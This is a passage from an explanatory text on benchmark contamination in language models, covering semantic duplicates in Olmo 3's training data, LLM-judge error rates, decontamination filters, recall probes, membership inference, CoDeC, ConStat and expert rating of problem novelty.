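Two other benchmarks gave very different results. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the ten training texts closest to each puzzle and found exact duplicates of 49.5% of the puzzles. The copies were in the reinforcement-learning data, even though Olmo 3's developers use ZebraLogic to test their models. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose by 4.5 percentage points during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, but practice on the other tasks at that stage may also have helped.

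MuSR contains long murder mysteries that a program generates from a tree of facts. The closest texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40 to these mysteries, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read those texts. This is a useful check on the search, because a search that found duplicates for every benchmark would be suspect.

### What the judge counts as a duplicate

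For the MBPP and CodeForces pairs, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, classified how the two problems were related and gave its reasons and confidence. A training text counted as a duplicate if it contained the test task or a harder task that included it. For instance, CodeForces has an easy and a hard version of a problem about cutting a polygon-shaped cake into triangles. The easy version was in the test and the hard version was in the training data, so the pair counted as a duplicate. The reverse would not have counted, because solving the easy version does not fully solve the hard one.

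Spiesberger and colleagues then used a second prompt to check whether the training problem in selected matches gives "significant algorithmic insight required to solve a major part" of the test problem. This criterion is looser than their definition of a semantic duplicate, which requires that learning to solve the training problem be enough to solve the test problem. Under the second prompt, the handshake question could pass as a duplicate of the diagonal question, since counting pairs is a major part of the solution. The CodeForces rate therefore probably includes some pairs that have similar methods but don't meet the stricter definition.

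A language model also sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by how the two texts differed:

| Training text compared with the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary task, such as keeping even numbers instead of removing odd ones | 1.6% | 4.1% |
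| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The most common duplicates thus have a large surface distance from the test item and a small method distance. They are the hardest to judge. In one MBPP exercise, the solver must find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any unbroken part of a string. In the matching exercise from the training data, the solver must find the largest sum of any unbroken part of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two exercises are the same. A good programmer sees this at once, but a beginner who has learned to solve only the list exercise may not.

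The judge also ignored whether the training text solved the problem correctly. In one matched CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Bob wants Alice to eat as few as possible. The training data contain this problem with a program that wrongly chooses Bob's moves so that Alice eats as many as possible. A model trained on this text has seen the problem without a correct solution. Audits could usefully record whether the attached solution is right, since seeing a correct solution is likely to affect a model differently from seeing a wrong one.

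### How the judge's errors change the results

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge by labelling pairs by hand and running it ten times on each. They used 23 CodeForces pairs for each type of relationship and up to 20 MBPP pairs. The judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs where the training problem was a harder version of the test problem, and 16.5% of such pairs in MBPP. Where the training problem covered only part of the test problem, it wrongly accepted 4.3% of the CodeForces pairs and 5.5% of the MBPP pairs. It also accepted 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs, but none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs. Its answers were fairly stable from run to run, though stable answers can still be wrong.

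Because the judge missed more duplicates than it invented, Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are underestimates. This is plausible for the share of retrieved texts that are duplicates. As an illustration, take a judge that finds 70% of true duplicates and wrongly flags 5.5% of other texts, which are close to the worst rates in the hand-labelled samples. If p is the true share of duplicates, then

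share flagged = 0.70p + 0.055(1 − p)

Among the most similar 0.1% of texts for MBPP, about 40% counted as duplicates. Setting the share flagged to 0.40 gives

p = (0.40 − 0.055) ÷ (0.70 − 0.055) ≈ 0.53

so the true rate would be near 53%. This correction depends heavily on the 70%, which comes from only 23 pairs. A sample that small is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 49% to 84%, and p would then lie anywhere between 79% and 44%.

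The 40% may also be too high. Spiesberger and colleagues multiply it by 0.1% to estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of each MBPP exercise. Over 257 exercises, this adds up to about a tenth of all training examples, unless many texts are duplicates of several exercises. A tenth seems like a lot for a general corpus. Such overlaps may really be common, since many exercises share an algorithm, but the judge may also be too lenient.

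False flags matter much more for the share of items with at least one duplicate. As a second illustration, suppose that an item has no duplicates at all, and that each of its 100 closest texts has an independent 5.5% chance of a false flag. The chance that the judge flags at least one of them is

1 − 0.945^100 ≈ 0.9965

or more than 99.6%. Nearly every new item would count as contaminated. To keep this chance below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one text in 2,000.

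This is why a second check is necessary. If it had the same 5.5% error rate and made its mistakes independently, both checks would wrongly match a given text 0.3% of the time, and a new item would have a 26% chance of at least one false match. Real checks are less independent. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues' second prompt includes the reasoning from the first, with a warning that it may be wrong. A person who reads the flagged pairs is a better second check, and can stop at the first true duplicate for each item.

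The CodeForces results limit how high the false-flag rate could have been. If no CodeForces problem had a real duplicate, a rate of 1.4% per text would still produce a match for about 76% of the problems. The actual rate can't have been much higher, since almost a quarter of the problems had no match. But a sample of 23 pairs for each type of relationship is too small to distinguish a rate of 1%, at which 63% of new items would get a false match, from a rate of 0.1%, at which only about 10% would. The 75.9% for CodeForces is therefore less certain than it looks. The MBPP result is much more reliable, because the closest text alone was a duplicate for 90% of the exercises, and a single text gives only one chance of a false flag.

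### Why filters leave duplicates behind

Developers also search their training data to delete test material before training. This is called *decontamination*, and most published methods look for shared strings of words. GPT-3's 13-word rule removed few of the duplicates in Olmo 3's corpus, and none of the published methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5%. In fine-tuning experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues also found that training on semantic duplicates can raise benchmark scores, so the duplicates left behind can affect results.

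The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already run a filter based on 13-word sequences over at least part of the data. That removed much of what such a filter can catch before the search began. The 6.5% is a good estimate of the share another pass would remove, but the same methods would remove a larger share of the test material in raw web text.

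Developers still rely on word matching for the largest datasets because it takes little compute. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search of all the training data for shared 8-grams and acknowledges that this search will miss paraphrased or translated items. *IronLLM* (2026) reports a compromise in which developers searched the pre-training text with n-grams and the smaller fine-tuning data with embeddings, an LLM judge and then human inspection.

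Embeddings cannot replace the judge. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) tested eight rules for deleting test material from 16 collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, which together contain about 1.67 million items. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without seeing the similarity scores. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the rest. The table gives results for three collections that Xin had set aside for a final check. *Precision* is the share of flagged pairs that really are test material, and *recall* is the share of all retrieved test material that the rule flags.

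| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or high word overlap | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Mainly an LLM judge | 98% | 98% |

Among 80 training problems that Xin checked more closely, the 0.80 rule would have deleted 59, 52 of them by mistake. The rule with the judge would have deleted six, with no confirmed mistakes and one case that the reviewers couldn't settle. Its 98% recall applies only to retrieved pairs, so it doesn't account for duplicates that the initial search missed.

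These results look more favourable to decontamination than those of Spiesberger and colleagues, partly because the definitions differ. Xin's reviewers treated a problem with the same template and different numbers as a different problem, so they counted deleting it as a mistake. Many of these pairs would qualify as semantic duplicates, because the method is unchanged. Yang and colleagues found such a pair in GSM8K, with a training question about the ages of Diane, Alex and Allison and a test question about those of Emil, his father and his brother. They left open whether it should count as contamination. I would choose the definition according to its purpose. Xin's suits a developer who wants to keep useful practice material, while the broader one suits a tester who wants to know whether the solver had to find the method.

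A developer can also check a search by planting altered copies of test questions and counting how many it finds. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a test with more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The alterations ranged from typing errors to translations and abstract restatements. The developers mixed these with a similar number of other questions from the same fields. Their judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA Diamond questions, and it wrongly flagged only one of the other questions.

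Planting duplicates gives the auditor a large sample with known answers. But the developers made every planted duplicate by altering a test question, while the most common duplicates in Olmo 3's data were different problems solved by the same algorithm. A judge may well miss a larger share of those.

### Comparing an item with new human writing

The calibrated similarity score of Davydov and colleagues is an alternative to a yes-or-no answer. They built it for the outputs of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open-data models, and it has three stages:

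1. Retrieve the 100 chunks of the corpus with the closest embeddings to the output.
2. Cut the output into passages of a fixed length and compare each with the retrieved text, using a slower model that matches the two texts token by token. Keep the highest score for each passage, and repeat this for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens.
3. Divide each score by the median for new human writing of the same kind and length.

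The token-by-token comparison is necessary because embeddings rank chunks only approximately. In one check, the comparison moved the second-ranked chunk to first place more than 700 times. It rarely did this for chunks ranked between 90 and 100, so Davydov and colleagues conclude that retrieving 100 chunks is enough. This holds for finding the single most similar text, but 100 may not be enough to find every duplicate, as the CodeForces problems illustrate.

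Unlike Spiesberger and colleagues, they searched whole corpora. This took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, mostly to compute the embeddings. Scoring the models' answers to a benchmark of factual questions then took only about 1.5 hours of graphics-processor time, and the researchers have published the embeddings. A complete search is therefore practical for a small open corpus, especially if many testers share the same embeddings.

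To check a test item, an auditor would use the problem and its solution in place of the model's output. The baseline would be new problems with solutions of similar length. Suppose an item's closest match has a raw score of 0.72 and the median for new problems is 0.60. The calibrated score is 0.72/0.60 = 1.2, so the item is closer to the corpus than a typical new problem. But half of all new problems score above 1, so the auditor also needs to know how widely their scores vary. The auditor could then send an item to the judge only if it scores higher than 95% of new problems.

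Comparing passages of several lengths would be useful, because a high score for a long passage would suggest a copy of the whole problem, while a high score for a short one might come from one familiar step in an otherwise new solution. Davydov and colleagues summarise each set of outputs by its median score. For a single test item, the highest score is more informative, because one copied passage can give away the solution.

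The scores also depend on the baseline. When Davydov and colleagues replaced the human answers to the factual questions with a second set of approved answers, the scale changed and two models swapped places in the ranking. Their broader findings held, including that training models to follow instructions made their answers less similar to the corpus.

Even after calibration, the method mostly measures wording and content. Two versions of SmolLM2 answered a GSM8K question about a slow car with the same two steps: 60/2 = 30 miles per hour, then 480/30 = 16 hours. Yet one answer scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. An auditor could use these scores to decide which items to examine first, but would still need a judge to compare the solutions.

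### What a search can miss

An audit covers only the text the auditor searches, and developers often transform text before training on it. They may have language models rewrite web pages or produce new exercises from old ones. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus of web text translated into 36 languages. Its developers used n-grams to look for test material in the source text before translation. A paraphrased test problem that this check misses can appear in all 36 languages. Multilingual embeddings may find the translations, but an auditor who searches only the source text will find one copy. Spiesberger and colleagues believe that Olmo 3's pre-training data contain relatively few deliberate rewrites, so the rates they report may be too low for models trained on more of them.

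Reinforcement learning leaves even less data to search. A model may practise in an *environment*, a program that sets tasks and rewards good results. Some environments generate a new task each time. Even a published, fixed list of tasks omits the model's own attempts, which are what it learned from. The search by Spiesberger and colleagues covered the published reinforcement-learning tasks for Olmo 3 but, as they note, not the environments behind the most advanced models. To audit those environments, someone would have to run the task generator or keep a log of the training.

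A search also misses a method whose steps are spread over several documents, because it compares an item with one chunk at a time. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can remain after a filter has removed the original questions, and that a model may combine these partial clues. The paper does not measure this, and it is hard to test with a search. An auditor could search for each step of a solution separately, but a routine step such as halving a double count would turn up almost everywhere, so someone would still have to decide which step was the difficult one.

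## Estimating exposure when the training data are secret

A similarity audit requires the training data, and the developers of most leading models keep theirs secret. Outsiders have to search other text instead, or infer a model's exposure from its behaviour. Some of these methods need only the test item and a search engine. Others need the probability the model assigns to each token, which commercial providers often withhold.

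### Searching a stand-in corpus

An auditor can look for an item on the public web or in an open collection of web pages. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed about 46 terabytes of such text, including three early-2025 crawls from Common Crawl, a public web archive. For each test item, they took the 50-character strings that begin at successive words and calculated the share that appeared in the index. They called an item "clean" if that share was below 20% and "dirty" if it was 80% or more.

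They found more than trivial overlap for 12 of the 24 benchmarks they checked. When they found a question, the correct answer usually appeared with it. The highest rate, 40%, was for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. For such tests they searched only for the passage, not the questions about it, so a match exposes less of the test.

A hit proves that the text was public when the crawler collected it. A developer who trained on web pages from that period could have included the text, but may have used other pages or filtered it out. A miss proves even less, because the three crawls amount to about 3% of Common Crawl's full archive, and developers also train on licensed, private and machine-written text.

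This method classifies each item separately, but only by its wording. The handshake and tournament questions share no string longer than 22 characters, so the tournament question would count as clean even if the handshake question were in the index. An auditor could instead search the stand-in corpus with embeddings and a judge, as in the search of Olmo 3's corpus. Developers collect training data from much of the same web, so a problem with many duplicates in one large corpus probably has some in others.

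### Asking the model to recall the item

An auditor with access to the model can give it the beginning of an item and check whether it continues the item word for word. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, cut each item at five points and checked whether the model predicted the next five tokens exactly. Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, predicted the tokens correctly at all five points for 223 items in GSM8K's training set, which developers may legitimately use, but also for 25 items in MATH's test set.

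Some continuations are easy to guess. Many people could finish "this counts every handshake" with "twice" without having read the solution. Arbitrary details, such as a character's name or an odd choice of number, are better evidence of exposure. Similarly, a model asked which test an item comes from may recognise the style of an AIME problem, whose answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, without having seen that problem. The exact year and problem number are harder to guess.

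A model's failure to recall an item is weak evidence that the item is new to it. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) consider exact reproduction too high a bar for prose that a model has read only once. Suppose a model has seen half the items in a test, and a probe detects recall of 20% of the seen items but also falsely indicates recall of 1% of the unseen ones. If the probe indicates recall of an item, the chance that the model has seen it rises from 50% to 95%, but if the probe does not, the chance falls only to 45%.

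OpenAI found evidence of recall on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from public Python projects. The model has to change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new `edit_only` parameter in Django, a toolkit for building websites, but the task description did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then implemented it.

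GPT-5.2 may have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, and a programmer who follows Django might know it too. But a capable solver who followed the task description could still fail the test that this knowledge helped with, so success on that task is poor evidence of reasoning.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 knew the answers, so another model checked that it had not given too much away in the strongest cases. The published examples vary in how much they prove:

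- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and reproduced the fix exactly, which is hard to explain without exposure.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint about missing usernames. Its fix also covered missing passwords, as the original did, though the hint did not mention them.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. The original fix had deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from an older copy of the code.

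OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It published examples of recall but not how often recall occurred, so readers can't tell how much of each score depends on memory. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning never produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

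Recall probes can test whether a single item was in the training data, but they tend to miss semantic duplicates because they check for memorized wording. A pupil who has learned the handshake solution can answer the equivalent tournament question without being able to recite its wording.

### Token probabilities and membership inference

*Membership inference* is the attempt to tell from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods start from the probability that the model gives to each token of the text. Suppose that for a text of three tokens these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The *loss* is the average of −log₂ of the probabilities:

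(1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33 bits

If the probabilities for a second text are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is (3 + 2 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.67 bits. With a threshold of 2 bits, an auditor would classify the first text as seen and the second as unseen. But the first text may be a common phrase. To allow for this, the auditor can subtract the loss of another model on the same text. If the other model's loss is also 1.33 bits, the first text is probably just easy to predict.

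Researchers usually grade such tests by their *AUC*, the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen seen text as more likely to have been seen than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion weights. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every type of text except computer code.

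They suggest two reasons. Developers usually show a model each text only about once, among an enormous number of others, so a single text leaves little trace. The "unseen" texts were also partly familiar. The average unseen biomedical paper shared 41% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. The choice of unseen texts made a large difference, as these AUCs for Wikipedia articles and the largest model show:

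| Unseen articles | Loss alone | Loss minus that of another model |
|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the seen ones | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| The same, but with few shared word sequences | 0.666 | 0.677 |
| Written more than three years later | 0.680 | 0.796 |

The improvement in the last row comes largely from changes in topics and language over time. Several earlier studies that reported success had separated seen from unseen texts by date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) re-examines eight datasets used to evaluate membership tests and finds that, on each, a simple classifier beat the best published test without using the model. For one set of Wikipedia articles, the classifier could look for dates or count words.

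Better methods improve detection only to a limited extent. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models on random parts of a dataset so they could compare the loss on each text between models trained with it and models trained without it. With ordinary training, the AUC still never reached 0.7. Repetition made texts easier to detect; for one model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it was trained on half the data twice instead of all the data once. A widely copied test item may therefore be easier to detect than an ordinary web page, but an outsider can't train hundreds of copies of a commercial model to check.

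Membership inference can seldom show whether a large model was trained on a particular test item. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that it works only when the auditor pools evidence from many documents. Later training can also hide the evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that most detection methods performed close to chance on reasoning models.

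Semantic duplicates of training texts can look even newer than unseen text. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with others of similar meaning. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of unseen texts as training data, the test flagged only 2.3% to 8.2% of the altered texts. The substitutions had made the wording less predictable while leaving nearly all the content intact.

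### CoDeC: adding examples to the prompt

*Contamination Detection via Context* (CoDeC) judges a whole dataset by how the model reacts to examples from it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Take one text from the dataset and calculate the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens.
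2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of it and calculate the average again, for the original text only.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. A negative result means that the example lowered the model's confidence.
4. Repeat this for every text. The score is the percentage of texts with a negative result.

An example from a dataset usually helps a model that has not seen the dataset, because the example shows the format and vocabulary to expect. Zawalski and colleagues gave a small model a GSM8K question about ticket prices at a ball game, followed by one about the number of pupils in a class. The model had not trained on GSM8K, and the first question raised its confidence in most tokens of the second. But when they gave it two physics abstracts from its training data, the first lowered its confidence in nearly every token of the second. The researchers think the model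 already knew the style, so the example taught it little and disrupted the word sequences it had memorised.

A CoDeC score above 80% counts as strong evidence of contamination, and a score below 60% counts as no evidence. Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, while the loss alone reached 0.757. The unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so differences in date could have contributed to the separation. A second experiment reduces this concern, because training models on previously unseen datasets raised the scores above 90%.

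CoDeC needs token probabilities, but Lau and colleagues developed a similar test that needs only the model's output. They ask the model for the next token with and without the examples, and check whether the examples turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. With 100 documents and 16 positions in each, this takes 3,200 requests. Their test's AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a test of whether models could continue the documents word for word.

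CoDeC scores can be misleadingly high or low. The open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. Chat training had made it poor at predicting ordinary text, and it kept predicting that the passage would end and a dialogue would start. The largest models tend to score very low. Zawalski and colleagues think these models rely less on memory, but the models may still have seen the items and learned the solutions.

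CoDeC detects semantic duplicates better than a search for exact wording does, since training on reworded items also raised the score. But training on one part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, raised the score for MMLU questions the model had never seen. An auditor therefore can't tell from the score which items have duplicates, or whether the model has merely practised the format. A duplicate that uses the same method in a very different format, such as the handshake problem in a forum discussion, might hardly affect the score.

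### ConStat: comparing two benchmarks

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as a score that is too high compared with the model's performance on similar problems, whatever the model has read. The method needs only test scores. The auditor gives a group of other models both the suspect benchmark and a similar reference benchmark, then fits a curve that predicts the score on one from the score on the other. The curve accounts for any difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks.

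In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, and the curve predicts 37% on the suspect one. Its actual score there is 72%, 35 percentage points higher than predicted. Repeating the calculation with random resamples of the items and models shows how easily chance could produce such a gap.

What the excess means depends on the reference benchmark. An excess over reworded copies of the original items shows that the model depends on the wording. An excess over new items of the same type shows that some of its success is limited to the original items. Testers can have a language model write such items or, as a later section describes, commission new benchmarks that closely match old ones. An existing benchmark for the same skill gives the broadest but least certain comparison. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K compared with another mathematics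 benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format caused much of this, because the other benchmark required a multiple-choice answer without any working.

The ConStat paper tested its method on 61 models deliberately trained on test items or reworded versions of them. Comparing performance on the test items with performance on new items detected 98% of these models. Comparing performance on the original and reworded items detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. This second comparison did not detect the GSM8K models trained on reworded items, because they did equally well on both versions.

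ConStat assesses a whole benchmark rather than individual items, and it can miss semantic duplicates if they teach a method that also works on the reference items. A pupil who has practised handshakes will do as well on a new question about diplomats as on the tournament question, so there is no excess. By Dekoninck and colleagues' definition, that pupil's score is sound, even if the test was meant to show who could find the method unaided. The curve also doesn't reveal exposure that all the models share. Such shared exposure could easily occur with MBPP, since every one of its exercises had a duplicate in Olmo 3's corpus.

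### Why exposure is not distance

These methods estimate whether a model has seen an item or a dataset, not how far the item is from what the model has seen. Suppose an auditor correctly concludes that two models have never seen the diagonal question, but only one of them has practised handshake problems. The question is much newer to the model that hasn't practised them.

The strength of the evidence can't be used as a measure of distance either. A low loss may come from common phrases, and a middling CoDeC score may come from a dataset with very varied texts. *TRACER* (2026), which presents a method for finding contamination in code, notes that it is often hard to distinguish contamination from generalization with tests based on behaviour. Better statistics may not fully solve this, because a model that has learned pair counting from other problems will assign the tournament solution a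 high probability, much like a model that has read it.

An auditor can still use these methods to remove items. If a model reproduces an item's arbitrary details, a correct answer to that item is weak evidence of reasoning. If the model doesn't reproduce them, the auditor still doesn't know how far the item is from the training data.

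## Asking experts to judge novelty

An expert can compare two problems by the method used to solve them, even when the problems share no wording. Suppose a test asks, "Can you connect 15 computers with cables so that each has a cable to exactly 7 others?" A mathematician will recognise the *handshaking lemma*. Adding up every computer's connections counts each cable twice, so the total must be even. But 15 × 7 = 105 is odd, so no such network exists. A text search would be unlikely to match this question to an equivalent one about people shaking hands.

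Experts also recognise standard tricks. The sum 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + … + 1/(99×100) looks laborious, but each term 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1). The middle terms cancel, leaving 1 − 1/100 = 99/100. An examiner who knows the trick won't count another sum of this type as new.

Programs that invent problems need experts to check whether the problems are new. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, a program that produced 6.7 billion geometry problems with proofs. Some were lemmas that olympiad coaches already knew. Two expert students examined a batch by hand before the researchers submitted ten problems to competitions. One appeared in a Chinese competition, and two reached the shortlist of an American one.

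### How olympiads screen proposals

Two groups of experts judge problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A selection committee first reduces participating countries' proposals to a shortlist. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) write in *Brains vs. Bytes* that the committee considers originality, mathematical depth and suitability, and wants solution ideas to be as new as possible. A jury of team leaders then picks the six contest problems from the shortlist, which had 32 problems in 2019, according to Kreussler. The leaders can recognise problems from their own countries' competitions that a small committee might miss.

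The committee keeps the problems secret once it has them. The IMO (2020) regulations kept the 2019 shortlist confidential until contestants had sat the 2020 papers. This stops contestants from seeing a problem early, but they may still have met its idea in an older contest.

Other olympiads define originality differently. Under the rules of the International Young Physicists' Tournament (IYPT, 2025), the committee first discards dangerous problems, unfeasible problems and repeats of the tournament's own past problems. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, grades the novelty of the task separately from the novelty of the solution. These two grades correspond roughly to surface distance and method distance. According to IOI's *ISC procedures and policies*, a variant of a known problem can still make a great contest problem if its solution is surprising.

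Known problems still get through. Several examples come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where contestants compare problems in public. A commenter on a post by jqdai0815 points out that one Codeforces problem closely resembles a 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem. The IMO problem is to prove that if you list every set of r numbers chosen from 1 to n, the average of the sets' smallest members is (n + 1)/(r + 1). For n = 3 and r = 2, the sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the average is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3. The programming problem gives a list of values for n and a list of values for r, and asks for the pairing that makes the sum of these averages largest. A contestant who remembers the formula only has to match the large values of n with the small values of r.

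The first case may have been an accident, but another in the same discussion was deliberate. A Vietnamese programming contest used an extension of an IMO problem about four months after the olympiad and named the source. Monogon (2022), who writes problems for Codeforces, found an informatics olympiad problem with the same picture, constraints and sample test as one of Monogon's own, and suspected copying. These reports come from people who happened to notice a match, so they can't be used to estimate how often screening fails.

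### Designing a rating exercise

A tester can turn expert judgment into data by having several people rate each item independently. The instructions have to specify what to compare, since the tournament question has a fairly new statement for the pupil who knows the handshake problem, but not a new method. Comparing only the key idea is quicker, but it doesn't suit a problem with several hard steps. To compare methods, the raters need a solution as well as the statement, preferably the solver's own, because the distance between methods depends on which solution is used.

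The raters also need a scale with a clear meaning for each level, for example:

- 0: an earlier solution works once the names and numbers change
- 1: one routine step is new
- 2: all the steps are familiar, but the rater knows of no solution that combines them
- 3: the rater can't trace at least one idea to an earlier source

For the handshake pupil, the tournament question would get a 0, and the diagonal question, which is solved by subtraction, would get a 1. Raters can instead compare two items at a time and say which is newer. They then don't have to decide where novelty begins, but this method only ranks the items.

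Raters should not know who or what produced a solution, or how others have rated it. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind check in which a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of research ideas. Each pair had one idea by a person and one by a language model, in random order and without labels. The professor judged the human idea more novel in every pair. The professor may still have guessed some of the sources, because an experienced reader can sometimes recognise a model's style.

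The work took about five hours, or ten minutes a pair, and the professor cited earlier work where relevant. A tester should limit the time and sources for a literature search, and have raters write down the closest match they find so that anyone can check a verdict of "known". A verdict of "new" only means that the rater found nothing within those limits.

More raters help if their mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But three specialists in the same field may all miss a method from another field, so it's better to choose raters from different fields and to let one documented match outweigh two raters who found none.

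### Measuring agreement

Two raters will agree on some items by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose that Ana and Ben each decide whether 20 items need a new method:

| | Ben: new | Ben: known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: new | 6 | 3 | 9 |
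| Ana: known | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 6 + 9 = 15 items, or 75%. Ana answers "new" for 9/20 of the items and Ben for 8/20. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "new" for 9/20 × 8/20 = 0.18 of the items and both say "known" for 11/20 × 12/20 = 0.33. The expected agreement is therefore 0.51, and

κ = (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

Now suppose they again agree on 15 items, but all 15 are "known", and each of the other five looks new to only one of them (three to Ana and two to Ben). Expected agreement rises to 0.78 and kappa falls to −0.14. They still agree on 75% of the items, but no item looks new to both. For this reason, a tester should publish the whole table, especially if few items are new.

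Twenty items are also too few for a precise result. With the figures in the table, the approximate 95% range for kappa is 0.10 to 0.88. With 200 items and the same proportions, it would be about 0.37 to 0.61. Weighted kappa suits the four-level scale better because it treats a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 0 and 1.

High agreement between annotators on a related task can be misleading. Sternlicht and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 on 50 items, but the task was to say whether a reviewer's comment called a paper novel. An annotator can do this almost perfectly even if the reviewer was wrong about the paper.

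### Novelty scores from peer review

Peer review produces many expert ratings of novelty. In 2022 and 2023, reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, scored each paper's "technical" and "empirical" novelty and significance. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found that these scores are hard to separate from a paper's overall quality. For each type of novelty, they selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. A paper's group correctly predicted whether the conference accepted or rejected it in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty.

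They then compared the reviewers' scores with those of automatic systems. RAG-Novelty, which has a language model rate a paper after retrieving related work, did far better than the others, with a rank correlation of 0.69 with the technical scores, where 1 would mean the same order. But when Liu and Zhai replaced the summary of related work with a random other paper's, the correlation was still 0.68. The model's ratings apparently depended on how good the title and abstract sounded, since it couldn't have worked out what was new by comparing the paper with the wrong literature.

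Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the swap because, judging by the published counts, 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group, which left little difference in novelty to detect. Choosing only extreme cases also exaggerates the overlap between novelty and acceptance, and the form combined novelty with significance. Still, it would help to have raters score difficulty and elegance separately, so that they don't express admiration for a problem through its novelty score.

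Liu and Zhai's benchmark uses no human scores. It gives a system a paper and a pool of earlier papers, changes the pool, and checks whether the novelty score moves in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of the paper to the pool should lower the score. In a harder test, they reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and inserted each into a different paper in the pool. The table shows how often the score fell for six of the ten systems. An unchanged score counts as a failure.

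| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | Quarter of the claims, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% |
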